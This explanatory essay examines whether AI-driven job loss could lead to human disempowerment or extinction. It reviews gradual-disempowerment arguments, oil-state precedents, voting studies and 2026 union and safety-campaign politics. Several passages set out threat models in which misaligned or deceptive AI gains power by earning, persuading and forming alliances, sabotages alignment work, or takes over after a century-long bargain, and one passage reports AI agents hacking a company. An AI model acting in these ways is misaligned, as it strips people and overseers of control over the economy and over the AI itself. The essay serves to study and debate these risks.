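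Ownership of the companies, computers and robots that run the economy is more likely to last, especially if their owners live for a very long time and pay little tax. But ownership depends on somebody enforcing it, and a government that represents everyone could still redistribute it in a later century. Political rights therefore matter more, because people can correct an unfair distribution if they keep the vote and the state's machines obey the law. If they lose both, the next ruler may undo even a fair distribution. Trammell and Patel hope that ordinary people could keep some power even after nobody needs their work, but that depends on how humans as a whole might lose control to AI.

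MacAskill suggests keeping such decisions open for as long as possible. Governments could delay allocating space resources, and new institutions could expire unless people renewed them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years, and the countries that created Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with a temporary agreement that they later renegotiated. MacAskill warns that he has not examined his proposals in depth and that some could do harm.

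MacAskill proposes an international rule that humans must supervise work done by robots. The rule would protect some jobs, and it could also delay the point at which the economy runs without people. Voters would then have more time to decide who should own the machines while employers still needed human workers. He proposes that governments agree on the rule together because a country that adopted it alone might fall behind.

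## Whether mass unemployment could lead to human disempowerment or extinction

Permanent inequality would make the future worse for people who survive. The independence premise would also be false if mass unemployment made people less likely to survive, or survivors less likely to have any say over what happened to them. This connection is not obvious, because replacing call-centre workers with AI does not kill anyone, and an AI that set out to kill everyone would not need to take their jobs first.

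### Cause, common cause or early sign

Mass unemployment could cause a catastrophe, very capable AI could cause both, or unemployment could be an early sign that AI is becoming dangerous. Each possibility would call for a different policy.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a scenario in which mass unemployment could directly cause a catastrophe. AI becomes capable enough for employers to use it widely, and people lose their jobs and can no longer afford what they need to survive. In that scenario, income support would reduce the risk of catastrophe as well as relieve hardship.

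Mass unemployment could share a cause with human disempowerment or extinction without leading to either. An infection can cause both a fever and organ failure, and bringing down the fever doesn't cure the infection. Similarly, if AI agents could do every job and were also trying to seize power, a government could pay employers to keep all their staff without making anyone safer.

If unemployment is only an early sign of human disempowerment or extinction, governments should watch it closely, but subsidising jobs might hide the sign. It could also fail to appear. Karnofsky thinks AI could transform the world while almost everyone still has work.

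Unemployment and extinction are separate issues unless job loss contributes to the catastrophe. Katja Grace's essay of April 2026 treats them as the same issue in many cases, but most of her argument describes a common cause of both. She thinks people will lose influence once more capable agents with different goals exist. Such agents might kill everyone in one step, but they could also gain power by ordinary means, such as earning money, investing it well, making alliances and persuading voters. Grace finds it implausible that people would be unemployable and yet still compete successfully in politics. In her view, unemployment would just be the most visible part of a wider loss of influence. She compares asking which of the two worries someone more to asking whether they wear a seatbelt to avoid flying through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

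The comparison is fair if AI agents have goals of their own. But Grace accepts that losing access to jobs alone would probably not lead to extinction, so her argument is mainly a reason to work on AI agents' goals. To refute independence, we need an argument that people lose protection when they lose their work.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Krueger co-wrote with Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others, starts from the fact that companies and governments look after people partly because they depend on them. Companies need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and at least some consent from everyone else. Even a selfish ruler has a reason to keep the population fed, because starving people can't pay taxes or win wars.

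AI could remove this dependence without a sudden leap in ability and without any system plotting against us. jesswhittles sets out the economic part of the argument. AI becomes more efficient than people at most mental work, and employers who refuse to use it lose business to those who do. In earlier waves of automation, people moved to other tasks, but this time human labour would play a smaller role in the whole economy. AI systems would control more of the resources and make more of the decisions about what to produce. Eventually the economy might become so adapted to the needs of AI that nobody maintains the supply chains that keep people alive.

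The state could change in a similar way. Officials might let AI draft laws and run public services because it does both better, while a growing share of tax revenue might come from AI companies. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) describes the end point as an effective bureaucracy controlled by AI, with no working means of democratic participation.

In culture, AI would produce most of what people read, watch and talk to. Until now, belief systems that left their followers unable to work or feed themselves have tended to die out. If machines did all the work, such beliefs, including the belief that people should hand the world over to AI, could last much longer.

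Losing human influence in one area would worsen the losses in others. Suppose an AI company supplies half of a government's revenue and asks for weaker rules. Ministers agree because they need the money. Voters hear from their AI companions that the change is progress, and workers who object can't threaten a strike because few employers need them. The company then grows faster and supplies even more of the revenue. The loss of influence could be permanent even if everyone involved acts sensibly from their own point of view.

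*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A city that relies on AI to run its water supply doesn't meet this definition if its council can still replace the system. A rich and healthy population might meet it if people could vote but their votes no longer changed anything.

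### A smaller share of a larger economy

People could lose much of their economic influence even if their wages fell only modestly. For example, if economic output rose tenfold and the labour share fell from 60 to 5 percent, total wages would fall by about a sixth.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 |
| Income of owners | 40 | 950 |
| Workers' share of spending | 60% | 5% |

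Suppose total income rises from 100 to 1,000 while total wages fall from 60 to 50. Wages have fallen by only a sixth, which is painful but no worse than a deep recession. However, if everyone spends what they earn, workers' share of all spending falls from 60 percent to 5 percent. This matters most for things in fixed supply, such as land. If everyone spends a tenth of their income on land, its price rises tenfold and workers' share of it also falls from 60 percent to 5 percent. Data centres and solar farms could then displace homes and farms even though workers earned almost as much as before.

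Workers' influence over the government would shrink in the same way. With a 30 percent tax on all income, their share of revenue would fall from 18 of 30 units to 15 of 300. A general strike would cost the government at least 60 percent of its revenue in the first economy, and more if the machines stopped too, but only 5 percent in the second.

The labour share is a poor guide to living standards. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages, so a technology that reduced it would raise pay. But the paper also warns that democratic governments could become less stable if workers own little of the capital. A falling labour share may therefore be a better indicator of people's bargaining power than of their poverty.

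If the other 95 percent of income in the example goes to human owners who control what they own, the result is extreme inequality rather than the disempowerment of humanity.

### From lost bargaining power to extinction

An earlier report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), explains how people might lose control of that 95 percent as well. It describes an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming as bleak, but "not yet a global threat to human survival". The threat comes from autonomous corporations, companies that AI runs without human managers.

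Idealists might set up the first fully automated companies to make finance or supply chains more transparent. Others could take over manufacturing, and later mining, oil drilling and forestry, which would supply the rest with raw materials. If some group of these companies could maintain itself and expand entirely without people, humanity would have no bargaining power. The machine economy might then use up resources or release waste until people could no longer live on Earth. The companies could protect people, but they would have no economic reason to. No one would be responsible for making the whole system safe, because it would not have been built by anyone's decision.

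ARCHES also describes a slower danger. If machines do nearly all the work, people may become physically and mentally weaker and handle dangerous technologies badly. ARCHES recommends tracking measures such as attention span, numeracy and physical health to catch a decline early. In this scenario too, job loss would be a cause of catastrophe, though people could stay capable without being employed, as many retired people do.

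Retired people also show that unemployment alone need not kill anyone, since they live on pensions, savings and property. One reader of Grace's essay extended this objection to an extreme case in which a single person controls every AI and ends all welfare payments. That person and their family would still have plenty to eat. Billions of others might starve, which would be one of the worst crimes in history, but humanity would not be extinct. Job loss could therefore lead to extinction only if no human kept control of enough resources to live on.

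A pensioner's security also depends on other people. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses their pension may go hungry. If everyone lived like a pensioner, they would all rely on somebody else to respect their claim to an income.

### Would governments still look after people?

Some countries already get much of their income from oil or minerals, without needing most of their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future AI economy to these countries. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that relies on taxing wages benefits from building schools, since educated workers earn more. Oil revenue weakens that incentive, and many oil-dependent countries have stayed poor or badly governed, a pattern economists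 call the resource curse.

Drago and Laine expect AI to create the same incentives in a stronger form. Oil runs out and needs people to extract and guard it, while AI keeps improving and could also replace soldiers and civil servants. They doubt that people's preference for humans in some jobs would help much. Parents may want a human teacher for their children, but that won't keep a school open if nobody has a reason to fund it. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, a shorter version of the argument, adds that a basic income would not replace work as people's main source of bargaining power.

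Oil states vary more than the comparison suggests. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had a single autocratic ruler, in power since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among the resource-rich states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

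Drago and Laine also discuss the two countries, citing research that attributes the difference to the rulers' fear of revolt. According to this research, rulers who faced a credible threat provided welfare to win support. But they doubt that the threat of revolt would have this effect with advanced AI, because a government could detect most plots and put down uprisings with autonomous drones.

Norway is a better precedent. It has saved more than $300,000 per citizen from its oil income, and its people are among the richest and happiest in the world. However, it was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner suggest that oil and minerals may harm democracy only in certain periods or places. They point out that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource wealth helped them industrialise.

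This should make us doubt that governments automatically abandon people they don't need. But Americans and Canadians also worked on farms and in factories and mines, and their governments relied on them as soldiers. No country has yet been able to function with almost no work from its people, so the oil states are only weak evidence of what would happen in one that could.

Paying people would not be hard. In the earlier example, a 10 percent tax on the owners would raise 95, almost twice the workers' remaining wages. But a government might stop collecting the tax and paying it out once it could safely do so. *Token Taxes* therefore recommends passing a tax on AI before governments lose the incentive. The advice is sensible, but an early law protects people only if later governments can't easily repeal it.

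Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies approached oil's share in those two countries, governments would be starting to depend on AI companies as oil states depend on oil. jesswhittles points to another measure, AI's share of GDP, from *Gradual Disempowerment*.

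### Could the owners lose control too?

The researcher Tom Davidson accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could take away most people's power but doubts that everyone would lose it. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems received no wages, all income would go to human owners. Even if AI systems were paid, competition might push their wages down to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly build more computers. Governments could tax anything the systems earned above that cost.

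Kulveit replied that these protections rely heavily on the state. Property rights and taxes work only while somebody enforces them, and ordinary investors may struggle to own a fair share of a rapidly changing economy. People can also own something in name without controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue on behalf of the king, but monarchs, who once had a lot of say over how to spend it, now have almost none.

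Another commenter thought the example supported the opposite conclusion, because English kings lost much of their power by force. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave up their remaining powers with that history in mind. If AI replaced human rulers in the same way, it would look much more like the sudden takeover that people already worry about than like a gradual loss of control. This is a good criticism, though the example does show that officeholders can keep their titles and incomes after losing their power.

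Davidson's main objection is that truthful, aligned AI systems would warn the people in charge that they were about to lose control. Only a few dozen people would run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments, so they should be able to agree to stop. Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is one-tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

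Kulveit doubts that the people at the top have so much control even now. He sees a president or chief executive as partly a servant of the institution, and expects institutions to align AI with their own interests. An AI loyal to the American state might leave officials approving decisions they had no real part in. The alternative, an AI loyal to the president personally, would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals, or why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's aim of protecting its people.

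A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* gave a different reason why leaders might not save themselves. They could knowingly accept a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI takes over. Once some leaders accept, others have to follow or lose out before the century ends. The co-author also expects safer AI to perform much worse than the alternatives, so competition could stop companies from using it even if researchers know how to build it.

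It is debatable whether this case is free of misalignment. If an AI does what its owner wants, the owner could tell it to protect human interests after the hundred years are over. The bargain makes sense only if such an AI is unavailable or too expensive. The distinction may not matter much to ordinary people, since a safe system doesn't protect them if nobody uses it.

To test his own view, Davidson also wrote the most persuasive opposing case he could. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs. Their AI systems direct more than 99 percent of the resources they handle to ends that no person values, though they are not trying to seize power. Anyone who refuses to use them falls behind, and people who do use them adopt beliefs that justify it, such as that AI has a right to its own projects. Countries can't agree to stop because none can check that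 another's AI will keep its word without inspecting its code, and none will allow the inspection.

Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely. One weakness is that it requires the AI to stay partly misaligned for years, even though millions of AI systems working on the problem should either solve it or, if they are sabotaging the work, turn out to be power-seeking after all. He also found it hard to believe that everyone would die, because people would see the danger coming and have a strong incentive to stop it. In his version, people mostly survive but fail to make good use of the rest of the universe.

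### Would people resist in time?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh describe developments that reinforce each other but don't include enough of the resistance that could slow or reverse them. People respond to what they think a technology will do as well as to what it does, just as customers who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects the prospect of very powerful AI to produce conflict before the AI arrives, which he calls a social singularity.

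People who lose their jobs can vote, strike and protest, and they would have years to notice what was happening. This is a strong objection to the idea that disempowerment will happen by default. Davidson argues that a sudden takeover may leave no time to react, but a gradual loss of power gives us time to understand the problem and use AI to help solve it, so he would leave most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later.

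But resistance is most effective while people still have something to withhold, such as their labour. Dockers can close a port by striking if the port needs them. Once the cranes are automated, dockers can only block the gates, and the owners may have machines to remove them. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed, and he accepts that conflict can also lead to sudden changes for the worse.

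Institutions might also stop needing people before unemployment rises. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy that relies partly on workers' savings to finance investment. In the model, it can be best to start reducing that reliance while the savings are still valuable, because workers' incomes are expected to shrink. The model covers only finance, but the same reasoning could apply elsewhere. For example, an army that expects to have robots in ten years may stop improving conditions for its soldiers today. If so, waiting for mass unemployment before acting could mean acting only after people had lost much of their influence.

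### What would have to be true

For job loss to lead to extinction, AI would have to do nearly all essential work, including mining, generating electricity, making computer chips and fighting wars. A reader of jesswhittles's post doubts that AI will take over most human thinking, because people keep inventing new mental tasks, as they invented reading and programming. But new tasks would protect people only if humans did them better or more cheaply than AI and somebody important needed the results.

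The route also requires some failure of alignment or control. If at least one person could still command a reliable AI, humanity would probably survive in some form. This seems to support Davidson's view that gradual disempowerment adds little to the familiar worry about misaligned AI. However, according to one reply to him, economic change could still matter because even a badly misaligned AI might have to keep people alive if they remained indispensable. Terrible governments have mostly not killed a large fraction of their own citizens, perhaps because the governments needed them.

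We can put this in a formula. Let m be the probability that the AI systems running the economy are seriously misaligned. Let d₀ be the chance that such systems cause extinction while they still need people, and d₁ the chance once they don't. Losing our economic importance then adds

m × (d₁ − d₀)

to the risk of extinction. If m is 20 percent, d₀ is 10 percent and d₁ is 50 percent, it adds 8 percentage points. If m is only 2 percent, it adds 0.8 points, which is still about as bad as displacing a billion workers by the earlier comparison in years of life and lost income. If alignment is certain to succeed, it adds nothing. These probabilities are only illustrations, but they show that an economic change can be dangerous even if it could never cause extinction without misaligned AI.

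The gap between d₁ and d₀ may be small for a very capable system. An AI that could plan for decades might wait until it had built enough robots, and one that didn't care whether it survived might not wait at all. People's economic importance is most useful against misaligned systems that can't yet replace everyone, and it gives people time to notice the problem and shut the systems down.

The protection comes from being needed, and people can have jobs without being needed. If a government paid companies to keep translators whose work AI could do, the translators would be better off, but d₁ would stay the same. A basic income would not reduce d₁ either, and jesswhittles notes that it gives people money but not power. She suggests asking which jobs people should keep for the sake of humanity as a whole, such as some in politics and infrastructure. That list would be very different from a list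 of the workers hurt most by job losses. It might include a few thousand engineers who can run a national power grid by hand and leave out millions of call-centre staff.

So independence is probably false, but most ordinary labour-market policies would do little to prevent extinction in this way. The policies most likely to help would keep people in control of things that AI needs, such as electricity, chip factories and weapons. They would be expensive, and, as with MacAskill's rule on supervising robots, a country that adopted them alone might fall behind. ARCHES therefore recommends ways for companies and countries to coordinate so that people, and AI systems aligned with them, remain economically relevant.

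## How economic upheaval changes the politics of catastrophic risk

People who lose their jobs can still vote, and the governments they elect decide how to handle powerful AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Job loss could therefore change the risk of extinction through politics, long before machines could run an economy without people. Angry voters might raise the risk by electing leaders who manage these dangers badly, or lower it by forcing governments to restrain AI.

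### Economic trouble as a risk factor

An existential risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without being a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might leave most of humanity alive but could push governments to use nuclear weapons or to develop something worse.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied this idea to the AI that existed then, when most writing on extinction from AI was about hypothetical, far more capable systems. In one of their examples, social media algorithms polarise voters, who then elect politicians who refuse to compromise and so fail to pass laws against serious dangers. Distrust also weakens the response to a pandemic, because quarantines and vaccines work only if people cooperate. Rivalry between countries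 over AI can also draw money away from work on other dangers and tempt developers to skip safety work.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen write about information and power rather than jobs. But if mass unemployment also polarises voters, it could lead to the same deadlock.

Job loss has a larger part in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), the source of Hazra and colleagues' idea of a gradual catastrophe. The paper calls this kind of catastrophe accumulative rather than decisive, because many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse from which it never recovers. Kasirzadeh imagines that by 2040 AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for an adequate basic income, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Surveillance and faked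 videos have destroyed trust. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh responds to this objection by arguing that the modern world is much more connected, so a crisis in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. But the world recovered from COVID-19, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that they cause permanent collapse.

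The scenario also has so many causes that we can't tell how much job loss adds. Hackers could black out three continents even with full employment. Unemployment would probably matter more after the blackouts, when governments short of tax revenue had to restore order among people who already distrusted them. Kasirzadeh leaves testing the idea with simulations and historical data to later work.

### How economic shocks change votes

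We know more about how economic shocks affect elections. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010, and many American factory towns lost jobs as a result. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compared the politics of places whose industries were more and less exposed to Chinese competition. It used only the part of import growth that came from China's growing ability to export, so that changes in American demand would not distort the comparison.

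Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican to Congress rose by 11.8 percentage points more in districts at the 75th percentile of exposure than in districts at the 25th. The Republicans' overall share of the congressional vote did not clearly rise, but they seem to have won more of the close races. Moderate Democrats lost the most. Conservative Republicans gained in mostly white areas, while liberal Democrats gained where white people were a minority. Donations from the most left-wing third of donors rose by about 35 percent more in the more exposed districts, and those from the most right-wing third by about 23 percent more. Exposure had no clear effect on donations from moderates.

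In presidential elections, the same difference in exposure added only about one percentage point to the Republican vote, but that can decide a close election. Autor and colleagues calculate that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won in 2016, assuming imports affected the result only through local vote shares. They call their evidence "strong though not definitive", and several of the estimates are only marginally significant.

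Robots seem to have had a similar effect in Europe. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They used each person's background and the region's old mix of occupations to estimate which jobs that person would probably have held before robots spread. Current jobs would have been misleading, because a welder who had lost his job to a robot and now worked in a shop would have looked safe from automation. They combined these estimates with how easily robots could do those jobs and how quickly the country was adopting robots.

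People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the researchers worked. This is a large difference, since average support was only about 5 percent. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for other causes, such as hostility to immigration. More exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

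The rise of the Nazi Party is the most alarming precedent. The party won just over 2 percent of the vote in 1928 and about 38 percent in mid-1932, during the Great Depression. Between 1930 and 1932, Chancellor Heinrich Brüning cut public spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) compared about a hundred cities and a thousand districts over four elections to test whether the places these measures hurt most turned to the Nazis.

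In their summary *Fiscal austerity and the rise of the Nazis* (2020), Galofré-Vilà and colleagues report that each standard deviation of extra austerity, roughly the typical difference between places, went with a Nazi vote share two to five percentage points higher. Cuts to health and housing had the strongest effect. A failing local economy could have caused both spending cuts and Nazi votes, so the researchers allowed for local unemployment and output. They also used the fact that national cuts hit some cities harder because those cities had relied more on national money in 1929. Finally, they compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders, where economic conditions were similar but fiscal policy differed.

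The unemployed tended to vote Communist, while the Nazis gained more from people slightly better off, who still had something to lose from higher taxes and worse services. The United States also had very high unemployment in those years, without a comparable turn to extremism. So the political effect of AI may depend heavily on whether governments help people through the disruption. A government that cut services as wage tax revenue fell would repeat Brüning's mistake.

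AI could also affect voting differently from imports or robots. Chinese imports devastated particular factory towns, while AI threatens office jobs in many cities and so far mostly harms young people looking for their first job. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may not vote like a laid-off machinist. Colantone notes that firms using robots tend to prosper, so governments can tax them, whereas imports ruined whole industrial districts.

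### From votes to catastrophe

Nobody has measured how much political polarisation changes the risk of extinction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present the connection as a hypothesis and support it with plausible examples. The studies of voting cover effects only up to election results.

A more extreme legislature won't necessarily manage AI badly. Josh Hawley, who sponsored the bills on evaluating advanced AI and reporting layoffs, is a conservative Republican, the kind of politician who gained electorally from Chinese import competition. Deadlock can also prevent harmful laws. A Congress that cannot agree on safety rules may also fail to agree on subsidies for data centres.

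*Automation and its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred, 2025) describes more direct dangers from rapid job loss. Unemployment among highly educated people could increase the number of people with both the skill and the desire to use AI for an attack. The paper cites research on economic conditions and suicide terrorism to support this, but that research may not apply to attacks meant to kill everyone, which few suicide bombers have attempted. An authoritarian backlash could also make international cooperation harder, and instability within countries and tension between them could make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely.

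Germany is one historical example of the whole sequence. Economic hardship helped bring the Nazis to power, they started a world war, and the fear that they would build an atomic bomb helped persuade the United States to build one. Hardship therefore had some part in creating one of today's main existential risks. But we cannot infer from one case how often slumps lead to anything so dangerous, and most have not.

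### Could anger about jobs slow dangerous AI?

Voters angered by economic losses sometimes turn against the cause. Feigenbaum and Hall, cited by Autor and colleagues, found that members of Congress from districts hurt by imports became more likely to vote to restrict trade. This happened in both safe Republican and safe Democratic seats, and the effect was about twice as large in competitive seats. If AI took millions of jobs, politicians from both parties might also vote to restrict AI.

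Sterri and Skjelbred would like campaigners to use such a reaction. They respond to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who suggest that preventing small AI accidents could be a mistake because accidents might frighten the public into supporting a ban on dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred object that letting people come to harm for an uncertain benefit is hard to justify, and that a deceptive AI might give no warning before it was too powerful to stop. They think job loss would be a better warning, since companies could not dismiss it as a technical fault.

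In Sterri and Skjelbred's plan, AI replaces workers so quickly that people in many countries see it as a shared crisis. Unions, and perhaps small businesses that fear ruin, demand an international ban on frontier research, which produces the most capable AI systems. The unions mainly want to save jobs, but the ban also protects everyone from extinction. Sterri and Skjelbred think the change must be fast because, if it is slow, workers find other jobs, governments buy off the angriest groups, and people who lose their jobs blame themselves for not learning new skills.

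Sterri and Skjelbred accept the uncomfortable consequence that, in the short run, the plan might mean supporting faster automation and opposing measures that reduce the resulting hardship, such as labour protections, taxes on the use of AI, and a universal basic income. On this view, relieving hardship would remove a check on dangerous AI.

They defend the plan partly on the grounds that we normally allow companies to replace workers with machines, because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. But the plan would stop the technology before most of those benefits arrive, so workers would lose their jobs without the growth that is supposed to justify the loss. A campaigner who opposes unemployment benefits to keep people angry is also doing something worse than a company that buys a machine, because only the campaigner needs the workers to suffer.

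The plan could also fail in practice because dangerous AI might arrive before mass unemployment, as Karnofsky's argument about timing implies. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that AI companies need profits to attract investors, so they will have to sell systems that replace workers before they can afford to build ones that threaten humanity. But investors can also fund companies because they expect profits later, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face before any widespread job losses had appeared.

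Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some campaigners could speed up automation while others built alliances with workers. Another difficulty is that this would have to be kept secret, because unions would not trust people who had helped to destroy their members' jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the plan, which they have published, might defeat itself if the public found out.

The evidence on voting makes the plan look even riskier, since hardship has often helped nationalists rather than unions. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right study finds*, Stanig suspects that the decline of unions partly explains why anger about automation has helped the right. A nationalist government might restrict AI at home, but a ban on frontier research would need a treaty with rival countries, which such a government could be less willing to sign.

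A gentler policy of limiting how companies use AI would protect workers but let research continue. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that lifting the limits later would then release much more powerful systems all at once. This is a good reason to restrict research as well as use, but it doesn't justify denying unemployed people an income.

### Jobs and extinction in the politics of 2026

The politics of 2026 offers an early test of whether fears about jobs slow dangerous AI. Unions pressed for AI regulation while job losses were still modest. In February, Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, went to Sacramento to support California's unions, which accused Governor Newsom of leaving them out of discussions about AI and automation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Unions square off against AI — and Newsom — in push for regulations* (2026), union leaders hinted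 that members might not campaign for him if he ran for president. That matters because Democratic candidates rely on union volunteers.

Most of what the unions ask for would do little to prevent extinction, because a company could accept all of it and still train a dangerous model. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) describes a programme to limit surveillance, prevent discrimination by algorithms and give workers a say in how employers use AI. Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, said labour was "not anti-technology" and that AI should help workers rather than replace them. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, part of a policy series with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, calls for more bargaining power, and an earlier brief covers unemployment insurance.

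Unions elsewhere have similar concerns. In early November, LabourStart's *Artificial Intelligence* page included headlines about a call in Ghana for laws on AI job losses, a Canadian union's case for collective bargaining, and reports that Amazon used AI to track union activity.

Fears about jobs had not produced much federal law by the spring. Hawley's bill on layoffs would only collect information. In April, Broadband Breakfast described federal action as stalled. The AFL-CIO was turning to state laws and contracts with employers instead.

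Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further. At an event with union leaders in April, he renewed his call to pause AI development until the country had an adequate safety net for displaced workers, according to Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*. He had also proposed a law to halt data centre construction. Companies use data centres to train models as well as run them, so the law could slow dangerous research even though its supporters want to protect jobs. It would be less effective if companies built data centres abroad instead.

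If Congress passed a generous basic income next year, Sanders's condition of a safety net would be met and the pause could end, even though AI would be no safer. Economic relief could therefore remove a restraint on AI development, as Sterri and Skjelbred fear. But campaigners against extinction can address this without opposing the safety net, by asking for a second condition such as proof that developers can control their systems.

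Unions and groups that campaign against human extinction from AI have already worked together. In March, the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside ControlAI and Pause AI. The Future of Life Institute helped coordinate the declaration. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* lists supporters as far apart as the conservative Steve Bannon and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The declaration's 34 principles include keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrations of power. It also calls for criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm.

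Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, connected the two fears by saying that superintelligence could by definition "replace every human job". The institute spent $8 million on advertisements in five states where, it said, people were already feeling AI's economic effects. So people campaigning to prevent extinction were using concern about jobs to win support, without making anyone's job less secure.

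This alliance may not be very strong. Organisations can endorse 34 principles without agreeing on which to fight for, and a union that wins a good contract may have less reason to demand a ban on superintelligence. Unions can also have financial ties to the industry. Futurism reports that the American Federation of Teachers received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Safety campaigners have also begun to threaten politicians directly. In October, the group Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Union volunteers would make such threats more credible.

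### How large is the effect?

A rough calculation can show when economic upheaval would raise or lower the risk of extinction. Suppose an effective international agreement on frontier AI would cut the risk from 5 to 2 percent. Suppose also that upheaval adds 0.1 percentage points through war and misuse, whether or not there is an agreement. The change in risk, in percentage points, is then

0.1 − 3 × (change in the chance of an agreement)

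| How upheaval changes the chance of an agreement | Change in the risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points higher | 0.5 points lower |
| 5 percentage points higher | 0.05 points lower |
| No change | 0.1 points higher |
| 10 percentage points lower | 0.4 points higher |

These inputs are guesses, and changing them could easily reverse whether upheaval raises or lowers the risk. If an agreement would cut the risk by 3 percentage points, upheaval lowers the overall risk only if it raises the chance of an agreement by more than about 3 points. If the agreement would cut the risk by only 0.3 points, even a 20-point rise in its chances would not make up for the added danger.

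The effect could also be large compared with the direct harm of losing work. By the earlier comparison in years of life and lost income, a 0.4-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction is about as bad as displacing 500 million workers.

Economic upheaval seems more likely to raise the risk if governments leave people to cope alone. In the German evidence, the government withdrew help during a slump, and the European evidence suggests that insecure workers often lose faith in democracy. The case for a helpful backlash rests on the votes for trade restrictions and on an alliance that began in 2026, before job losses were widespread. Fear of losing work was enough to bring unions and safety campaigners together, so governments can protect people from hardship without giving up the chance of an agreement.
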